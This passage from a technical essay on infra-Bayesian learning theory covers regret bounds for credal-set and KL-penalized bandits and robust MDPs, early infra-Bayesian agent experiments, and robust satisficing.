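2. For each arm, find the worst reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid, and play the arm with the highest worst reward for a block of n rounds. If the ellipsoid contains no outcomes for some arm, play that arm instead.
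3. Average the outcomes of the block. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid can grow only about log n times, and each block where it grows adds at most about n to the regret. In the remaining blocks, the agent's average reward per round is within about 1/√n of what it expected. The total regret is therefore about n + T/√n, which is of order T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3).

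The improved method varies the block length. After every round, it computes how poorly the block's average outcome fits the earlier data, as a number that equals 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid and is larger outside it. When this number times the number of rounds in the block reaches 1, the method ends the block and enlarges the ellipsoid. A large misfit ends a block after a few rounds, and a small one, well inside the ellipsoid, ends it after many. When choosing an arm, the method lets nature pick any outcome in the ball, not just those in the ellipsoid, and adds a penalty to the agent's score that grows with the outcome's distance from what the agent has seen. With a penalty weight of about √T, the regret falls to order √T, up to logarithms. Over a million rounds, that is a thousand instead of ten thousand. No algorithm can improve on order √T, because the setting includes ordinary linear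 bandits, which have a known lower bound of that order. Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the T^(2/3) result and credit the improvement to the AI model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

The penalty in this score represents the agent's ignorance of which equations hold, although the score resembles a penalized robust value. The hypotheses are still credal sets.

The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations contain products of three quantities instead of two. The simplex case matters most for credal sets in general, since the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a simplex. In all three cases even planning is hard, meaning that an agent that knew the true hypothesis still couldn't find the best arm quickly. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case where learning is hard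 even though planning is easy.

With finitely many arms, the problem is easy again. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, earns almost as much as the best fixed arm would have, whatever nature does. If a hypothesis M is true, that arm would have earned at least T·V_M on average. So Exp3 has low maximin regret for every possible hypothesis, without needing any of them as input.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

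The theorems come without experiments. A different group built the first working agents in May 2026. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe an agent for stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. It stores its belief as a list of pairs, each a measure and a constant, keeps only the extreme points, and updates them by the infra-Bayesian rule. In each round it plays the policy with the highest worst-case value. As a check, they gave it a single measure, which leaves nothing for nature to choose, and its regret curves matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

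In the next test, nature chose the arms' winning probabilities afresh in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees a winning probability of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are certain of one corner of this range, some of which play arm 1. Neither kind of agent learns anything in this test. Regret is measured against the better arm in the actual environment, so arm 2 can lose at most 0.3 per round (0.4 against 0.7) and arm 1 can lose 0.5 (0.3 against 0.8). A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, as they acknowledge, so the comparison shows only that a badly chosen prior can increase regret.

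They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. With prizes of 10 and 1, leaving the smaller prize is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this again involved no learning, only planning in an environment that responds to the agent's policy.

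The last experiment does involve learning. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000, but not if the world is safe. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more but takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds, whereas the Bayesian agents need a prior probability that the world is risky. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull and runs of 100 rounds. The greedy agents play the arm with the highest value, and the Thompson agents draw a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and play the best arm under it.

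| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 29 | 125 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
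| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that follows from a very wrong prior, but does no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. It learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids that arm because it might be the trapped one.

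By the standard of maximin regret, this isn't a failure to learn. The agent's single hypothesis covers both kinds of world and guarantees 0.3 per round, which is about what the agent earns by playing the worse arm. If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses, low regret would require earning about 0.7 per round in safe worlds. To find out that the world is safe, the agent would have to risk the 1,000 many times, which a run of 100 rounds doesn't allow.

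Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent handles only small hypothesis spaces and problems without states, and that its regret still grows linearly with time. The experiments therefore aren't examples of learning in Appel and Kosoy's sense.

### Which infradistributions the theorems cover

Every hypothesis in these theorems is crisp, that is, equivalent to a credal set. Kosoy's bandits and those of Kosoy and Pathak have one credal set per arm. Appel and Kosoy assign a credal set to each action in their general hypotheses, and to each combination of step, state and action in their robust MDPs. The definitions depend on crispness, because an environment is consistent with a hypothesis when its distributions belong to the hypothesis's credal sets. The agent in the trap experiment also starts from a crisp belief, the worst case of two ordinary mixtures, and acquires nonzero constants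 only when it updates.

Kosoy said in an online discussion of the early bandit results that it isn't clear which infradistributions an agent needs. The learning results pointed to affine infradistributions, the credal sets defined by linear equations, which are a narrower class than the crisp ones. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm is consistent with this, since it also relies on linear equations. Other parts of the theory pointed to infradistributions that need not be crisp. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which tries to describe agents that don't place themselves at the centre of their world model, seemed to work better with cohomogeneous infradistributions. In these, the total weight and the constant of every minimal point add up to 1, as they did after the update in the signal example. Kosoy thought some synthesis might be possible but didn't know of one.

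In the same discussion, Kosoy doubted that learning guarantees need the infra-Bayesian update rule, and thought that good learning algorithms matter more in practice. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm doesn't use the rule. It tracks the bettors' wealth and which hypotheses are still under consideration, and each hypothesis stays the same credal set throughout.

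## Do the penalized hypotheses meet that standard?

Regret for credal sets is a maximum over the environments consistent with a hypothesis. A KL penalty, however, allows any departure from p that gives probability only to outcomes possible under p, so a test for penalized hypotheses needs a benchmark that falls as nature departs further from p.

There doesn't appear to be a published regret theorem for non-crisp infradistributions in general. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, the forum post announcing the thesis on linear bandits, Kosoy called the extension to non-crisp infradistributions "a natural open question" and left it out of the thesis because it would need too much extra context. The post *belief functions and decision theory* does define the hypotheses, as functions from policies to sets of pairs of a measure and a constant, where the constant can be nonzero.

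Aryal and colleagues did not prove a regret theorem for their agent, and the agent's finite list of pairs can't represent a KL-penalized hypothesis exactly. Such a hypothesis has infinitely many extreme points because KL divergence is strictly convex, so no minimal pair (μ, λ KL(μ‖p)) is a mixture of other pairs.

### A published benchmark that falls with the shift

The nearest published theorem comes from robust satisficing, in which an agent sets a target reward and looks for the action that misses it by the least when conditions change. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, study an agent that sees a reference distribution over contexts in each round and picks an action. The environment then draws the context from another distribution, which the agent doesn't know. In their insulin example, the action is a dose and the context is the amount of carbohydrate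 in a meal, which patients often estimate badly. The agent also has to learn the reward function f from noisy observations.

For a target τ, the fragility of an action x is the smallest k ≥ 0 such that

E_P[f(x, c)] ≥ τ − k·Δ(P, P_t) for every context distribution P.

Here P_t is the reference distribution, and Δ is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions based on a kernel. If we move the last term to the left, the condition becomes

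min over P of { E_P[f(x, c)] + k·Δ(P, P_t) } ≥ τ.

The left side is a penalized value with Δ in place of the KL divergence. Fragility is therefore the smallest penalty weight at which the penalized value reaches the target. Saday and colleagues solve for this weight given a target value, whereas a KL-penalized agent computes the value for a fixed weight.

If Δ is the change in the probability of winning (one choice of kernel gives this) and the target is 0.753, the gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 has a fragility of 0.753/0.9 ≈ 0.837. The guarantee at a true winning probability w below 0.9 is then 0.837w. At w = 0.549 this is 0.459, less than the KL guarantee of 0.549. At w = 0.1 it is 0.084, while the KL guarantee is negative.

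Their robust satisficing regret is

Σ max{ 0, τ − κ_t·Δ(P*_t, P_t) − E[f(x_t, c)] },

where κ_t is the lowest fragility of any action and P*_t is the true context distribution. The benchmark is the penalized value minus the penalty for the shift that actually occurred. Saday and colleagues proved that their algorithm has a regret of at most order γ_T·√T, up to logarithms, however large the shifts are. The factor γ_T limits how much T observations can reveal about f, and for the squared exponential kernel it grows so slowly that the bound is √T up to logarithms. The proof assumes that some action reaches the target under the reference distribution.

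The algorithm overestimates f where it has little data, so with high probability it never overestimates an action's fragility. It plays the action with the lowest estimated fragility. That action would meet the benchmark if f were as high as estimated, so the shortfall in a round is at most about the uncertainty in f at the action played. That uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

This is a regret theorem for a non-crisp hypothesis, since k·Δ is a convex penalty with finite positive values. But it covers an easy case, because the context distribution doesn't depend on the action, so nature departs from the reference by the same amount whatever the agent does. The agent also sees the reference distribution at the start of every round and only has to learn f. In a KL-penalized robust MDP, the agent doesn't know p, and nature can depart from the reference after one action but not after another.

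The experiments compared the method with an algorithm that guards against a ball of context distributions. On a synthetic problem, the ball algorithm found the satisficing action when its radius equalled the true shift, but settled on another action when the radius was three times too large or too small. In the insulin simulator, the ball algorithm did better than the method when it was given the exact shift in every round, and worse when its radius was too large or too small.

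*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the statistical theory of robust satisficing as underexplored. It starts from a 2024 result by Li and colleagues that the error of optimizers trained on one distribution and tested on another grows linearly with the Wasserstein distance between the two.

### What clean data provide

The theorems on KL-penalized MDPs concern a different task, in which the data come from p and a policy is scored by its penalized value. Appel and Kosoy point out that most work on robust MDPs assumes this setup, with the idea that an agent trains in a simulator and then acts in the real world. They drop the assumption because it requires an accurate simulator that the agent can model exactly.

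If the agent does have clean data, the theorems give it something in a hostile environment too. Suppose it has learned a policy whose penalized value is within ε of the best value V_λ, and it then plays that policy for T episodes while nature does as it likes. By the many-step form of the duality inequality,

E[total reward] ≥ T·(V_λ − ε) − λ·E[ sum of the KL departures along the agent's path ].

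Nothing further has to be learned at this stage, and nature's departures count only where the agent actually goes.

Without clean data, the same algorithms can fail. Suppose nature shifts the 0.9 gamble to its worst case of 0.549 from the first round. With λ = 0.5, an agent that treats its observations as samples from p estimates a winning probability of 0.549, then allows for a further shift, which lowers the value to 0.322. It therefore always chooses a sure 0.4 over the gamble. But the worst-case shift has already happened, and the gamble's expected reward is 0.549, so the agent loses about 0.149 per round, however long it plays.

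### Two ways to charge for departures

The definitions and derivations from here on don't come from a published paper. They use the duality inequality and theorems that earlier sections covered.

Start with a bandit, so that rounds don't affect each other. A hypothesis M gives each arm a a nominal outcome distribution p(a), and its value V_M is the highest penalized value of any arm. In round t, nature picks an outcome distribution θ_t(a) for every arm, possibly in response to the history. Write K_t(a) for KL(θ_t(a)‖p(a)). Penalty-adjusted regret is then the maximum, over everything nature could do, of

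T·V_M − E[total reward] − λ·E[ Σ charge_t ].

There are two natural choices for the charge:

- The played charge is K_t(a_t), the departure on the arm that the agent played.
- The full charge is the largest K_t(a) over all arms.

An agent that knows M can play the best arm a under M in every round. By duality, its expected reward in round t is at least V_M − λK_t(a), so its regret is never positive under either charge. The problem becomes difficult when the agent has to do well on several hypotheses at once.

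### One environment and two hypotheses

Suppose λ = 0.5 and there are two arms. Arm B always gives a reward of 0.55, both in the actual environment and under both hypotheses. Arm A gives a reward of 1 or 0, and in the actual environment it gives 1 with probability 0.5 in every round.

Under hypothesis P, the nominal probability for A is 0.881. Arm A is then worth −0.5 · log(0.881·e⁻² + 0.119) ≈ 0.717, and nature's best reply is to lower the probability to 0.5, which is its actual value in the environment. The penalty for that is 0.5 · KL ≈ 0.217. Under hypothesis Q, the nominal probability is 0.5, so the environment matches Q exactly. Arm A is then worth 0.283, and the best arm is B, which is worth 0.55.

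The regret per round is:

| Arm played | Against P, played charge | Against Q, played charge | Against P, full charge | Against Q, full charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.717 − 0.5 − 0.217 = 0 | 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.717 − 0.55 = 0.167 | 0 | 0.717 − 0.55 − 0.217 = −0.05 | 0 |

Under the played charge, no algorithm keeps regret low against both hypotheses. An algorithm that plays A in a share x of the rounds on average loses 0.167·(1−x) per round against P and 0.05·x against Q. The larger of these losses is smallest at x ≈ 0.77, where both are about 0.038. Over 10,000 rounds, every algorithm has a regret of at least about 385 against one of the hypotheses. This lower bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the class {P, Q} isn't learnable in this sense.

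There is only one environment here, and an agent that knew it completely would still have linear regret against P or Q. This differs from the kind of trap that *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes, where an agent would have no problem if it knew which environment it was in.

This happens because the penalized value of A under P includes 0.217 that the agent never receives. If nature really added this amount to the reward, A would yield 0.717 on average when P was the right hypothesis and 0.5 when Q was, so the agent could tell the two apart and choose accordingly. The hypotheses would also be crisp, as in the coin toss with a side lottery, where nature's departure set the odds of a real prize. In the actual environment A yields 0.5 on average, and this same reward has a different value under each hypothesis.

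The full charge removes the conflict. Nature has departed from P on arm A whether or not the agent plays it, so the benchmark drops to 0.5 in every round, and an agent that always plays B has no positive regret against either hypothesis. In any bandit, an agent that plays the truly best arm in each round earns at least as much as the arm that is best under M would, which is at least V_M minus the full charge. So no two hypotheses can conflict, and the agent is left with the ordinary problem of finding a good arm.

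With credal sets, we never have to choose between the two charges, because the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. If the agent ever plays, with positive probability, an arm on which nature has left the set, the charge is infinite and the hypothesis imposes no further requirement. If the agent never does, we can replace nature's forbidden choices on the unplayed arms with permitted ones without changing the history or the reward. Both charges therefore give Appel and Kosoy's maximin regret, at least with finitely many arms. Under a KL penalty, the charge for each departure is finite, so the agent in the example has to keep playing A to keep the benchmark low.

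### A positive result for finitely many arms

Under the full charge, Exp3 already learns every KL-penalized hypothesis about A arms. Its expected shortfall against any fixed arm is at most of order √(AT log A), even when nature responds to the agent's past play.

Fix any hypothesis M and let a* be the best arm under M. In every round, the expected reward of a* is at least V_M − λK_t(a*). Summing over rounds and subtracting Exp3's shortfall gives

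E[total reward] ≥ T·V_M − λ·E[ Σ K_t(a*) ] − (order √(AT log A)).

K_t(a*) is at most the full charge, so the penalty-adjusted regret is of order √(AT log A). As with credal sets, the bound holds for all hypotheses at once. The only property of KL that the proof uses is the duality inequality, so it works for every variational preference. This is a regret bound for non-crisp hypotheses, but an easy one to get, because the algorithm ignores the hypotheses.

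The Exp3 bound doesn't scale to decision processes. We can treat each policy as an arm, but with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁵, and the bound is vacuous until there are more episodes than that. Exp3's regret is also measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight, and some robust MDPs force exponential regret against that benchmark. For long episodes we need a theorem that uses the weaker maximin benchmark.

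### From KL balls to the penalty

Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust MDPs is such a theorem, and we can transfer it to KL penalties using KL balls. Episodes have H steps and no discounting. Let V_λ be the best penalized value for the nominal kernel p, and let W_ρ be the best worst-case value when nature's kernel must stay within KL radius ρ of p at every step.

Take any policy π and let nature make any choices inside the ball. By the many-step duality inequality, the expected reward is at least the penalized value of π minus λ times the expected sum of the departures. That sum is at most Hρ, since there are H steps and each departure is at most ρ. This holds for every choice in the ball and every policy, so

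W_ρ ≥ V_λ − λHρ.

The inequality can hold with equality for a single gamble, as it does for the 0.9 gamble with λ = 0.5 and the ball of radius 0.408.

The KL-ball model is an ordinary robust MDP with credal sets, so the crisp theorem applies once we divide all rewards by H to make the model 1-bounded. We have to switch to the KL-ball model before rescaling, because dividing the penalized model's rewards by H without also dividing λ by H would give a different hypothesis.

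In rescaled units the regret is of order √(H²S³AT) over T episodes, and in the original units it is H times as large. If every kernel that nature uses stays within ρ of p, then

E[total reward] ≥ T·(V_λ − λHρ) − (order H²·√(S³AT)),

up to logarithms. The algorithm doesn't need to know p, λ or ρ, because the theorem covers all 1-bounded robust MDPs at once. The guarantee is empty when ρ reaches β, since V_λ is at most H and the charge λHρ is then at least H.

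### Where the exponential went

The bound contains no factor e^{βH}, although every algorithm that learns the penalized value by sampling p needs exponentially many samples in the worst case. The two results are consistent because they use different benchmarks.

In the problems that are hard for sampling, the agent must determine whether a bad transition happens once in 22,000 tries or once in 11,000. The penalized value depends noticeably on the answer, but the expected reward under p changes by only 0.0004. An agent judged by the reward it receives therefore never needs accurate estimates of events it hardly ever sees. It can ignore the difference while nature leaves p alone, and if nature raises the probability to one half, the agent reaches the bad state on about half its visits and quickly gets plenty of data about it.

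For short horizons, the new bound isn't smaller than Essakine and Vernade's bound on penalized-value regret. With β = 1, 5 states, 2 actions and H = 10, and without constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, the new bound is about 1,600·√T and theirs is about 1,500·√T. At H = 20, the new bound is about 6,300·√T and theirs is about 311,000·√T. The algorithms for nominal data are also fast to run, unlike Appel and Kosoy's.

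### The largest departure and the average

The reduction uses the penalty for nature's largest departure from p in any round. Suppose nature follows p in 99% of rounds and lowers the gamble's success probability from 0.9 to 0.549 in the rest. The average penalty is 0.002, and a benchmark based on it would be 0.751. The largest penalty is 0.204, so the reduction guarantees only about 0.549 per round. An agent that always plays the gamble earns an average of 0.896 per round.

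Appel and Kosoy criticise a similar weakness in older regret bounds, which add a linear term for the distance between the real environment and the agent's models. Such bounds typically need a model that is roughly right in every state, but realistic approximations are often accurate only in certain regions.

Part of the problem can be solved without a new theorem. The crisp bound covers robust MDPs of every shape, so the radius can differ by step, state and action. If π* is the best policy under the penalty, the penalty per episode is then λ times the expected sum of the radii along the path of π*, under the worst choices nature can make within those radii. Allowing a large departure in some state adds little to this penalty if π* seldom reaches that state even when nature steers toward it. After actions that π* never takes, nature can be left unrestricted.

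We can also limit how long a departure counts by dividing the T episodes into blocks of n and restarting the algorithm for each block. The charge in a block then depends only on the largest departures possible within it. With T/n blocks, the regret grows to order (T/√n)·H²√(S³A). For n = √T, this is T^(3/4) times the same factor, which still satisfies Appel and Kosoy's definition of learnable. For example, over a million episodes with blocks of 1,000, a disturbance that lasts 10,000 episodes in a row raises the charge in at most 11 of the 1,000 blocks. The method doesn't help when brief departures are spread evenly over time.

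For bandits with finitely many arms, the Exp3 analysis accounts for each round's departure separately, so a bound on the average departure is enough. It seems to be open whether an algorithm can achieve this in episodic MDPs with regret polynomial in H, S and A.

### Two meanings of "learnable"

A KL-penalized hypothesis can thus be learnable in two senses:

| | From the nominal kernel | While nature interferes |
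|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Transitions drawn from p | Transitions drawn from whatever kernels nature chose |
| Success | A policy whose penalized value is close to the best | A total reward close to the benchmark, after the charge for departures |
| What the charge covers | Departures along the agent's own path | For MDPs, the largest departures, overall or per block |
| Worst-case growth of the bounds in the horizon | Exponential for fixed β | Polynomial |
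| A different environment after learning stops | The policy keeps its guarantee | No guarantee unless the agent goes on learning |

Neither sense implies the other. An agent that has earned a high reward under p may know nothing about the one-in-22,000 transition, and its policy may have a poor penalized value. Conversely, suppose an agent has clean samples from hypothesis P in the two-arm example and learns its penalized values perfectly. It plays A in every round, which is the right choice under P. When it then acts in the environment where A's average reward is 0.5, it never switches to B, so it loses 0.05 per round against Q.
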